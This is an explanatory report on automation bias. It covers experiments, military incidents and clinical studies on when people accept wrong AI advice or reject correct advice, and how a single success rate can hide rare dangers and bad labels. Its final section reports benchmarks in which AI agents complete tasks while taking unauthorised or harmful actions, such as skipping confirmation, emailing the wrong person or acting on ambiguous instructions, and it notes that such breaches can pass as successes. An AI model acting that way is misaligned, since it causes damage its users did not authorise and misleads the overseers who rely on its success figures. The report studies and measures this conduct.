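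At all three levels of accuracy, students were more likely to accept the aid's wrong answers (misuse) than to reject its right ones (disuse), even when the aid was wrong on four slides in ten. But the aids differed in actual accuracy, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of stating a figure.

*The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (2002), by the same group, reports the opposite result in three experiments with nearly 275 students. After viewing the slides, students chose whether their reward would depend on their own answers or the aid's. They tended to choose their own, even when feedback had shown that the aid did better.

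The all-or-nothing choice may explain the difference, as it may in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies. A student who saw nothing in a slide has little reason to reject the aid's answer about it, but a student who stakes a reward on the aid must accept several of its answers at once.

In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues then tested whether an explanation would help. Students at first assumed that the aid was trustworthy, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one. Those who learned why it might err, for example because a shadow can look like a person, trusted it and relied on it more. This happened even when the aid didn't deserve their trust, because the explanation made mistakes seem less alarming.

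### A high figure with visible reasoning

If people can see how an aid reached its advice, they might catch its mistakes whatever its success rate. Gegoff and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. Participants chose uninhabited vehicles for missions, a task much like the one Tatasciore and colleagues used. Before each block of missions, they learned how reliable the aid was. It was right 65% of the time for some participants and 90% for others, and some saw more of its reasoning than others.

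Participants with the 90% aid accepted more of its wrong advice, even when they saw more of its reasoning. Seeing more reasoning did help participants with the 65% aid, who then rejected less of its good advice.

Participants with the better aid could have found its errors by comparing the advice with other information on the screen, so accepting the wrong advice fits the definition of automation bias. They may have checked less because checking seldom revealed an error. The better aid was wrong in one recommendation out of ten, compared with about one in three for the worse aid.

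People with the 90% aid still made more accurate decisions overall, because it gave them far less wrong advice to accept. For example, accepting 40% of the wrong advice from an aid that is right 90% of the time leads to four errors in 100 missions. Accepting only 20% of the wrong advice from an aid that is right 65% of the time leads to seven.

Like Dzindolet and colleagues, Gegoff and colleagues changed the aid's actual accuracy. When the aid was more accurate, participants read a higher figure and also saw fewer mistakes, and either could have made them less careful.

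### "Extensive testing and training"

Sometimes people learn only that a system has passed a lot of tests. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how such a description affected 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, some of which were partly hidden.

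After most of their answers, participants received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their minds. They read either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still being tested and trained, and none of them saw an accuracy figure.

Participants changed their answer after 23% of all recommendations, but the switch fraction counts only recommendations that disagreed with their first answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice would be right. If it was right half the time, it would have contradicted about half of the first answers, so the switch fraction would be roughly 46%.

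After adjusting for other factors, people switched only about 1.7 percentage points more often when they read that an AI had been through extensive testing. The effect was almost the same for human analysts.

Most participants were also poor at the task. On average, they got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to welcome help from a well-tested adviser. But the description did not indicate how good the advice was in this experiment, so trusting the "extensively tested" adviser more would not have led to better decisions.

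Horowitz and Kahn also found that people with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch to an AI's answer. Their estimated chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background in AI and 16% for those with the most. The researchers think that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. These rates don't measure how often people followed wrong advice, so they are only indirect evidence of automation bias.

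In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers after 14% of recommendations, and the survey group did so after 23%.

The cadets also responded more to the description. The paper's analysis of this uses lower switching rates than its overall totals, but the comparison is striking:

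| Group | Adviser described as extensively tested | Adviser described as still being tested |
|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | 8.5% | 4.6% |
| Matched members of the public | 11.7% | 11.4% |

The paper concludes that cadets' trust in AI is better calibrated than the other group's. The cadets did pay more attention to the information about testing, which would help them with real systems if testing predicts performance. But the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, and the description didn't predict which advice was correct.

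Something other than military training may explain the difference. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the matched members of the public, so cadets had more reason to keep their own answers. The public survey also took place in 2022, before AI chatbots became common, and covered nine countries. Cadets were more likely than the public to say that AI has many benefits, but less likely to think it more accurate than humans.

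### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe both human and machine failures. The system misidentified the aircraft, and the army usually defaulted to the system's automated settings.

The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot had classified the aircraft as a missile. It also concluded that the Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder had probably failed, so the battery got no friendly reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

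In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also concluded that operators had learned to trust the Patriot's software, and said that the system's operation was largely automatic. Relying on automation suits a heavy missile attack, when people have no time to examine each target. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, while the enemy made only nine ballistic missile attacks.

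With so few real attacks, even a very accurate system could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system detected all nine attacks and mistook one in every 1,000 friendly flights for a missile. It would raise 41 false alarms, so only 18% of its alarms would be real. A crew that knew the system was right about 99.9% of friendly aircraft could easily trust an alarm far too much.

The investigators' findings about trust concern training, procedures and automatic operation. They don't establish that the crews saw a success rate or a confidence score, so the shootdowns can't show what effect such a figure has.

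Rejecting a system's correct output can be just as deadly as accepting its errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this under stress. The US Navy's investigation gave a slightly different account, in which the system's data showed the plane climbing but crew members reported that it was descending.

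Organisations can encourage either mistake through their rules and training. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) illustrates this with a case study of the Army's and Navy's air-defence systems. An accuracy display might do little for a crew trained to fire as soon as the system reports a missile.

### Students and serving personnel

Serving personnel don't always respond to an aid's accuracy as student experiments would suggest. *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2021) reports a US Army experiment with 22 trained drone operators. During an hour-long simulated mission, the operators searched a crowded civilian area for an important target while confirming or rejecting an aid's alerts about possible armoured vehicles. The aid was 90% accurate for half of them and 70% accurate for the rest.

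Two standard questionnaires detected no difference in trust between the groups. But on individual questions, operators with the better aid said that it analysed problems more consistently and that they would be more likely to believe it when unsure. The researchers had planned to recruit 34 people but fell short because of covid, so they could have missed a small or moderate effect.

Tired operators seemed to care more about accuracy. The difference in trust between the two aids was greatest among those who felt most fatigued after a working day of more than 12 hours. However, splitting 22 people by both aid and level of fatigue left an average of fewer than four in each group.

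Wilson and colleagues briefed operators on what the aid did, but don't report giving them a reliability figure. Their operators, like the army aviators in Ranes and colleagues' study, were busy with other tasks and may not have noticed how often the automation was wrong. A displayed figure might have helped them, as it helped Wang and colleagues' participants, but neither the Wilson study nor the Ranes study tested this.

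West Point cadets resemble serving officers more than most students do, but they aren't typical of the military. Those in the study volunteered from a single course, and the academy teaches its cadets about AI. Horowitz, who also co-wrote the cadet study, told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Serving personnel, unlike students in an experiment, may have orders to follow a system or fear blame for ignoring a warning that turns out to be real.

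The experiments also involve much simpler decisions than those armies now make using systems that suggest targets, such as Israel's Lavender and the US military's Maven Smart System. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If each person has to review many more recommendations, they will have less time to find the errors that still occur when a system's success rate is high.

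## What have studies of clinicians found?

Even experienced clinicians often follow incorrect AI advice, but clinicians also reject a lot of correct advice. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that varied only whether the advice was correct. Very few have varied a displayed accuracy figure or confidence score, so little is known about how these affect clinicians' willingness to override the AI.

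### Experiments that changed the display

Three experiments come closest to testing the effect of displaying a performance figure. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, doctors and nurse practitioners reported slightly less trust in an AI aid that displayed its performance figures than in the Centor score, a standard checklist for strep throat (an average of 4.65 against 4.95). But trust in that version of the aid didn't differ detectably from trust in two other versions, so the performance figures may not explain the lower trust.

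In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on spinal MRI scans, with and without a display of the AI's uncertainty. With the display, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. These measures can't show whether the display helpfully directed them to the doubtful parts of an outline or, more worryingly, led them to check less.

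The largest of the three is a 2024 experiment by Prinster, Yi and colleagues, summarized in the Radiological Society of North America's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024). 132 radiologists and 88 other physicians each diagnosed eight chest X-rays. They looked at each X-ray, saw a suggestion from a simulated AI, and then accepted, changed or rejected it. They had read that the AI performed about as well as experts. Six of its suggestions were right and two were wrong, and each came with a confidence score between 65% and 94%. Some physicians also saw a box around the suspicious area, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

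| Explanation | Accuracy when the advice was right | Accuracy when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the X-ray | 93% | 24% |
| Comparison X-ray | 85% | 26% |

Physicians reached the right diagnosis in about a quarter of the cases with wrong advice. They didn't record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so they might have made some of their errors without it.

The researchers found no evidence that the confidence score affected how useful physicians found the advice or how sure they were of their diagnoses. When the advice was right, the boxes improved radiologists' accuracy only if the score was low, and the other physicians' accuracy only if it was high. The researchers suggest that boxes with high scores especially swayed the other physicians, while radiologists were especially sceptical of comparison X-rays with low scores. However, the boxes were also more precise when the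 score was high, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the box.

The researchers also chose the scores at random, so a wrong suggestion was as likely to have a score of 90% as a right one. The average score of about 80% was close to the AI's true accuracy of 75%, but a physician who ignored the scores lost nothing. Every physician saw a score with every suggestion, so the experiment can't show whether displaying informative scores would lead to better overrides than displaying no scores.

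### Wrong advice from an AI with a perfect record

In the best-known experiment on automation bias among radiologists, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast images, and showed them a rating supposedly from an AI with each one. The researchers made the first ten AI ratings correct to build the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. They didn't vary a displayed performance figure.

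| Experience | Radiologists | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 11 | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81% | 25% |
| Most | 5 | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced group, who had been practising for more than 15 years on average, got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The least experienced were more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that rated a breast as more suspicious than it was.

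The least experienced radiologists were bad at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. They rejected about 20% of the right suggestions, and gave the right rating for only about 20% of the mammograms with wrong ones. They may have rejected other wrong suggestions but chosen another wrong rating. If these rates apply to the last 40 mammograms, this group was right about 62% of the time, and would have been right 70% of the time by accepting every suggestion. So trusting the AI too much was only part of their problem. The most experienced group rejected slightly less of the right advice and much more of the wrong advice.

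The first ten mammograms make the results harder to interpret because the AI got them all right. After seeing that, someone with no prior opinion of the system can reasonably expect it to be right about 92% of the time (11/12, by a standard rule for estimating a rate from a few cases). A system that is right 70% of the time would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time. The radiologists therefore had good reason to trust the AI before its accuracy fell to 70% without warning.

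No group practised with an AI that made mistakes, so the study was partly a test of how quickly radiologists notice that a good system has become worse, like the phone-screen experiment by Tan and colleagues. Systems can get worse in hospitals too, for example after a software update. But the results may exaggerate how often radiologists would follow wrong advice from a system they knew was wrong 30% of the time. Without a group that saw mistakes during practice, the effect of the perfect start is unknown.

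The experiment also compared radiologists' performance with right and wrong AI suggestions, rather than with and without AI, so the large gaps in the table probably combine a benefit from right suggestions with a harm from wrong ones. For example, if a radiologist would have been right 60% of the time alone, a fall from 80% with right suggestions to 20% with wrong ones would combine a 20-point benefit and a 40-point harm.

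*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (RSNA, 2023) suggests safeguards, including showing radiologists the AI's confidence in each output. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

### When the AI misses a cancer

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme in Britain read 60 mammograms with and without AI. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. They first read the mammograms alone, and six weeks later read them again with a commercial AI, which marked suspicious areas and gave each a score from 10 to 100. An eye tracker recorded where the readers looked.

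The researchers deliberately included many AI errors. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases and had marked something harmless in another 14. The median reader made more errors of omission with the AI, finding only 39% of the cancers it had missed (five or six of the 14), compared with 71% (ten) without it.

On the 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it, so they raised fewer false alarms when they used it. If they had followed the AI's marks, they should have raised more.

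The scores may explain this. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy case with three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the AI, compared with two with it. A reader who was already worried about an area might find a score of 10% reassuring. But with the AI, readers also became less likely to report the cancers it had missed, so they may have reported fewer suspicious areas in general. All of them read without the AI first, so practice or some other change over the six weeks could also have contributed.

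Eye tracking showed that readers searched slightly less when the AI had missed a cancer, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. Over a 25-second reading, the difference is less than one fixation. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain most of the missed cancers by itself. Some readers may have looked at a cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI hadn't marked it.

The 60 cases don't show whether the AI would help or harm readers overall, because the researchers chose so many on which it had failed. In another eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. They were better at telling which women had cancer when they had an AI that scored suspicious areas from 1 to 100. Neither study showed readers the same AI with its scores hidden,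 so the effect of the scores is unknown.

### Does experience protect clinicians?

More experienced clinicians are usually better at resisting wrong advice, but how much better seems to depend on the task. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk as a percentage. For each case, half of the residents saw an estimate that agreed with expert opinion, and half saw one at least 33 percentage points away from it.

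| Residents | Right management decision, good estimate | Right management decision, bad estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1–3 | 77% | 45% |
| Years 4–5 | 91% | 89% |

The percentage in this experiment was the advice itself, not a measure of how reliable the advice was, so the study belongs with those that varied whether the advice was right. But it shows that a precise-looking number can mislead people who lack the skill to question it. For cases of cancer, the junior residents chose the right management 92% of the time with a good estimate and 48% of the time with a bad one.

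The senior residents, though still in training, resisted bad advice far better than the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study, possibly because they read written descriptions instead of looking at images. When a description lists the typical signs of cancer, a reader can easily see that it contradicts a low risk estimate from the AI, whereas a radiologist first has to find those signs in the mammogram. The residents' AI was also wrong about half of the time, and they had no practice round in which it was always right to make them trust it.

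Experienced readers of brain scans were also less influenced by the AI's mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal fell from 63% to 23%. Among the most experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. Each of these percentages comes from only 30 ratings.

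Experience may matter most when an AI gives convincing reasons for a wrong answer. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a 2026 experiment at Seoul National University Hospital in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with help from two language models. GPT-5, which received radiologists' written descriptions of the images, was right 76% of the time, while the older GPT-4o, which received the images themselves, was right 27% of the time.

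When the models' explanations were better, readers had 21% lower odds of rejecting a correct suggestion but 71% higher odds of accepting a wrong one. In one case, the model misdiagnosed a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura as a synovial sarcoma, and four of five readers accepted its well-argued diagnosis. Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions.

Readers also used the advice better when the model was more confident, but seeing its confidence may not have helped them judge the advice. If a model is right more often when it is confident, people who tend to accept its suggestions will make better decisions in those cases, even if they ignore its confidence. The researchers would have needed to vary the displayed confidence separately to rule this out.

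Explanations have had different effects in other experiments. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, radiologists in a 2026 study followed deliberately wrong advice in 36% of cases when they saw it before reading the scan, and 34% when they saw it afterwards. Adding an explanation roughly halved both rates. In Prinster and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, physicians who saw boxes did no better with wrong advice than those who saw comparison X-rays. An explanation can expose a mistake by highlighting an irrelevant part of an image. But radiologists had made these boxes by hand to imitate a very good AI, so even the explanations for wrong advice may have looked sensible.

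Some of what these studies call automation bias may have little to do with automation. In *Do as AI say* (2021), physicians often failed to reject wrong advice whether the researchers said it came from an AI or a human expert. A doctor may treat any second opinion as evidence and look for signs that fit it.

### Why outcomes may not expose a bad system

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians correct their trust in an AI as they see how their patients do. In the study, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. They received no figure for the AI's accuracy.

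The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. But physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates.

By following the labels, physicians created evidence that seemed to confirm them. At the average treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover (0.89 × 70% + 0.11 × 20%), compared with about 48% of the others (0.56 × 70% + 0.44 × 20%). A physician who compared only the two groups' recovery rates would conclude that the AI was right. To discover the mistake, the physician had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, and few patients labelled highly sensitive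 went untreated.

This makes it harder to check a displayed figure against observed accuracy. The speed-dating workers saw a score based on the true answers, which their decisions couldn't change. A doctor's decisions change what happens to patients, so a useless system can look accurate even when the doctor immediately gets a truthful report of every outcome.

In a second experiment, the drug didn't work at all, and the physicians didn't realise this. The patients were invented and had no medical history, so doctors might do better with real patients, for whom they have other evidence to compare with the AI's label. But real outcomes usually take much longer to arrive than they did in this experiment, and the doctor may never hear about them.

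### Rejecting good advice

Clinicians often reject too much advice from an AI that is better than they are, although the experiments with deliberately wrong advice can give the impression that they accept almost anything. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) gave 13 ear specialists and trainees 100 images to diagnose, first alone and then, three months later, with an AI that was right on 95 of them. The AI gave a diagnosis with no confidence score or explanation.

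| Clinicians | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Share of contradicting advice they rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors | 79% | 90% | 34% |
| Senior residents | 65% | 94% | 16% |
| Junior residents | 54% | 87% | 20% |

Professors were the most accurate group without the AI, but senior residents did better with it, apparently because they deferred to it more. Every group would have done at least slightly better by accepting all of the AI's diagnoses. That result depends on the choice of images, because the researchers used only those on which two specialists had agreed. This left out the unclear cases, where a professor's doubts might have been most useful.

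The three-month gap also makes the rejection rates less certain, because a clinician who disagreed with the AI in the second session might have been overriding it or might just have seen the image differently than before.

Other experiments found much smaller gains. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists classified 24 cases and were right 63% of the time before seeing an AI's advice and 65% afterwards. Correct advice raised their accuracy by about three percentage points, and incorrect advice lowered it by about seven.

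*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of clinicians, describes a randomized trial in which physicians with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Rejecting good advice may be only part of the reason physicians with access scored lower than GPT-4 alone. Physicians who consult a chatbot have to decide what to ask it, so some may never have seen the answer it could have given.

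In Agarwal and colleagues' 2023 experiment, many radiologists overrode confident AI predictions that they knew were well calibrated. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, which leads to overriding too often. They also treated the two sources of information as if they were independent (correlation neglect), which can make a radiologist too certain when the AI agrees.

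This is some of the strongest evidence that calibrated figures aren't enough to make experts use an AI well. It is consistent with the findings of Dratsch and colleagues, because a radiologist can accept a wrong rating for one mammogram when nothing on the image is clearly inconsistent with it, and reject a correct prediction for another patient because of a strong first impression. Increasing trust in the AI would reduce the second mistake but make the first more common.

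### How blame affects overriding

Clinicians also have to consider how others will judge their decisions. In an experiment with mock jurors that Bernstein and colleagues published in 2025, more than 1,300 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In some versions an AI had found the problem, and in others it had missed it too. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, an article by a company that sells radiology AI, gives the share of jurors who held the radiologist liable:

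| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something an AI has found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

When some jurors also read that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who blamed the radiologist for missing the brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. A performance figure can therefore affect whether someone overrides an AI and reduce the blame if they do.

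The jurors' reaction is understandable, since a radiologist who sees many false alarms has a reason to doubt the next one. But if half of the AI's alarms are false, each flag still means a 50% chance of a brain bleed before accounting for the radiologist's own reading, and almost any doctor should investigate a risk that high.

The threshold rule shows how blame could change decisions. Suppose that missing a disease is four times as bad for the patient as a needless follow-up, but that the threat of a lawsuit makes it nine times as bad for the doctor. The doctor will then dismiss a flag only if it is more than 90% likely to be false, rather than 80%, and will follow some flags even though dismissing them would be better for the patient.

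Blame may have little effect when an AI's assessment is less alarming than the doctor's. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, people imagined receiving lung scan results and chose between immediate tests and another scan in six months. Only 48% followed the radiologist when the AI's assessment was more alarming than the radiologist's. When it was less alarming, 64% followed the radiologist, about the same as when the two agreed or there was no AI. This gives doctors who want to avoid complaints a reason to follow an AI's assessment when it is more alarming than their own, but not when it is less alarming.

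Neither experiment measured what clinicians do. Dratsch suggests that feeling accountable can make people less prone to automation bias, which may be true if they have to justify every decision. But if colleagues or lawyers examine only the cases where a doctor disagreed with the AI, agreeing will usually be safer. In a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the researchers varied the radiologist's behaviour and concluded that a different workflow could also reduce the risk of a malpractice claim.

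### Overrides in everyday practice

Clinicians seem far more willing to override a computer at work than in many of these experiments. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of prescription alerts. Most of those systems used fixed rules rather than modern AI, but their alerts interrupted doctors' work, as many AI alerts do.

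Clinicians can have a high override rate without rejecting good advice. Even the improved version of Epic's sepsis model produces mostly false alerts, so a doctor could correctly dismiss most of them. As with Ana and Carl in the first section, the override rate alone doesn't show whether the alerts the doctor dismissed were the false ones.

An experiment where someone judges a few dozen cases can't reproduce months of false alarms, or the pressure on a doctor to choose between reading an alert and seeing the next patient. It also usually doesn't let participants call a colleague or wait to see how the patient does. Even a helpful system takes time to check. In Taib and colleagues' study, the median reading took 25 seconds when the AI marked nothing and 34 seconds when it marked four or more areas. The researchers want AI companies to reduce missed cancers, because readers seem able to dismiss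 false marks, but warn against increasing the number of marks.

Experiments also include far more disease and AI errors than ordinary work. Two-thirds of the mammograms in Taib and colleagues' study showed cancer. In MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support, radiologists found cancer in 6.4 of every 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.0 of every 1,000 screened without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the AI also reduced the work of reading scans by 44%, and that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common than with standard screening. Radiologists in MASAI may still have missed some cancers because the AI missed them, but the benefits outweighed this harm.

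The AI's benefits also outweighed its harms in *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, where residents diagnosed children from an ordinary emergency department. The AI led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a right one in 1.5%. Neither this study nor MASAI tested whether displaying a success rate would change the results.

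Using an AI for a long time may also weaken the skill clinicians need to override it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics began using it routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the fall. If the AI did cause it, a success rate measured when the system was new could become misleading even if the AI never changed, because doctors would catch fewer of its mistakes.

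## Which harms does a success rate leave out?

A success rate can be accurate and still leave out the harm that an overseer is there to prevent. If dangerous cases are rare, they hardly affect the average. Developers may also have scored the system on a proxy for what matters, such as patients' medical bills instead of their health, or counted a task as completed without checking whether the system caused damage. Recalibrating the figure or repeating the same test would not fix these omissions, because they can occur even when the figure is accurate.

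### Rare dangers in a large average

Suppose a system gets 9,700 of 10,000 recommendations right, but is wrong in 80 of the 100 dangerous cases.

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cases | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |
| Other cases | 9,680 | 220 | 9,900 | 97.8% |
| All cases | 9,700 | 300 | 10,000 | 97% |

An overseer who sees "97%" beside a recommendation in a dangerous case might think it has a 3% chance of being wrong, when the chance is 80%.

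The overall figure wouldn't show whether an update had made the system safer. It would rise to 97.8% if the developers fixed all 80 dangerous errors, but also if they fixed 100 errors in ordinary cases and made the system wrong in all 100 dangerous ones.

Knowing the 20% figure would help an overseer who can recognise a dangerous case, because they could check or override nearly every recommendation in such cases. It would help much less if dangerous cases looked like the others.

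Criminal courts have a similar problem with tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) points out that if fewer than 5% of people reoffend after arrest, a tool that never predicts reoffending is more than 95% accurate.

Averages can also hide harm that happens only on some attempts at a task. *BARC-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, on 110 workplace tasks that sounded harmless but had risky consequences. Each agent tried every task five times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was safe on all five attempts in 72.7% of tasks, compared with 37.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If GPT-6 Astra made just one unsafe attempt at each of the remaining tasks, 94.5% of its attempts were safe. Someone who read "94.5% safe" might not realise that the agent had acted unsafely at least once on more than a quarter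 of the tasks.

### A label that stands in for the harm

To calculate a success rate, developers need a record of the right answers, and they often use whatever data they have. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined a widely used algorithm that helped US health systems choose patients for extra care, and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

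The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and its users treated this prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed. But health systems spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

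Better predictions of cost would not have solved this. Suppose a programme has 100 places and chooses among three groups of patients:

| Patients | Number | Yearly cost of each patient's care |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill, with good access to care | 60 | $10,000 |
| Moderately ill, with good access to care | 40 | $7,000 |
| Severely ill, with poor access to care | 60 | $6,000 |

An algorithm that predicted every cost perfectly would have a 100% success rate, but it would fill the programme with the first two groups and leave out half of the severely ill patients.

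A doctor could override the algorithm and give a place to someone in the third group. That would be the right decision for the patient, but anyone who checked it against the cost data would count it as a mistake. Comparing the algorithm's stated and observed accuracy can't reveal a bad label if both figures are based on that label.

Prediction tools in criminal courts have the same weakness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that researchers often measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions, although many crimes go unreported and arrests depend partly on police resources. They place more confidence in studies of outcomes that courts can record directly, such as whether a defendant turned up for a hearing.

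If a tool wrongly predicts that a defendant will reoffend and the judge detains them, nobody finds out that the prediction was wrong, because courts can't observe what the defendant would have done if released. So the records researchers use to calculate a success rate can omit many of the people the tool harmed. Some studies reduce this problem by using cases assigned at random to stricter or more lenient judges, because the lenient judges released defendants whom the stricter ones would have detained.

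### Tasks completed with damage along the way

Suppose an agent completes 97% of its tasks but commits a serious breach in 3% of those it completes. It then completes 94.1% of its tasks safely (0.97 × 0.97). Out of 1,000 tasks, it fails to complete 30, which its overseer will probably notice. It completes about 29 others with a breach, and these may look like successes.

Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, proposed a measure for this called Completion under Policy. They gave agents 375 tasks in workplace software, with rules such as asking the user before deleting a customer record or not inventing a bank account number on an expense claim. If C is 1 for a completed task and 0 for any other, V is the number of rule violations in that task, and T is the number of tasks, then

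Completion under Policy = (1/T) × Σ C × [V = 0]

The term in square brackets is 1 if the agent broke no rules and 0 if it broke any. An agent therefore gets no credit for a task it completes by breaking a rule, or for one it avoids by doing nothing.

The three agents completed an average of 24.3% of tasks, but only 15.0% without a violation. They completed 18.2% without a violation when one rule applied and 7.1% when five or more did. An organisation with dozens of rules could therefore see more violations than a test with few rules would suggest.

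These agents were weak by the standards of 2026, but later tests with stronger models also showed a gap. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 11 models on 201 office-style tasks, and *ShellBench* (2026) collected 84,600 attempts at everyday tasks. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) tested models that control robots, and the table shows the model with the highest success rate on one of its two task sets.

| Source | Completed | Completed safely | Share of completed tasks with a safety failure |
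|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues | 24.3% | 15.0% | 38% |
| *ShellBench* | 48.3% | 42.9% | 11% |
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | 89.2% | 77.8% | 13% |
| *SafeVLA-Bench*, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 44.2% | 46% |

The rows differ in their tasks and definitions of safety, so they don't show whether agents are becoming safer. The first three are also averages across several agents or models.

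Many of the breaches in *Task Success Is Not Enough* happened because an instruction was ambiguous and the model acted without asking what the user meant. On the 156 tasks with clear instructions, 4.1% of successful runs still caused damage that the user had not authorised.

In some tests, models with higher success rates have also done less harm. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), Claude Fable 5 completed 98% of 690 workplace tasks and took a harmful action, such as emailing the wrong person, in 1.9%. In an earlier version of the test in 2024, GPT-4 completed 43% of tasks and did harm in 26%.

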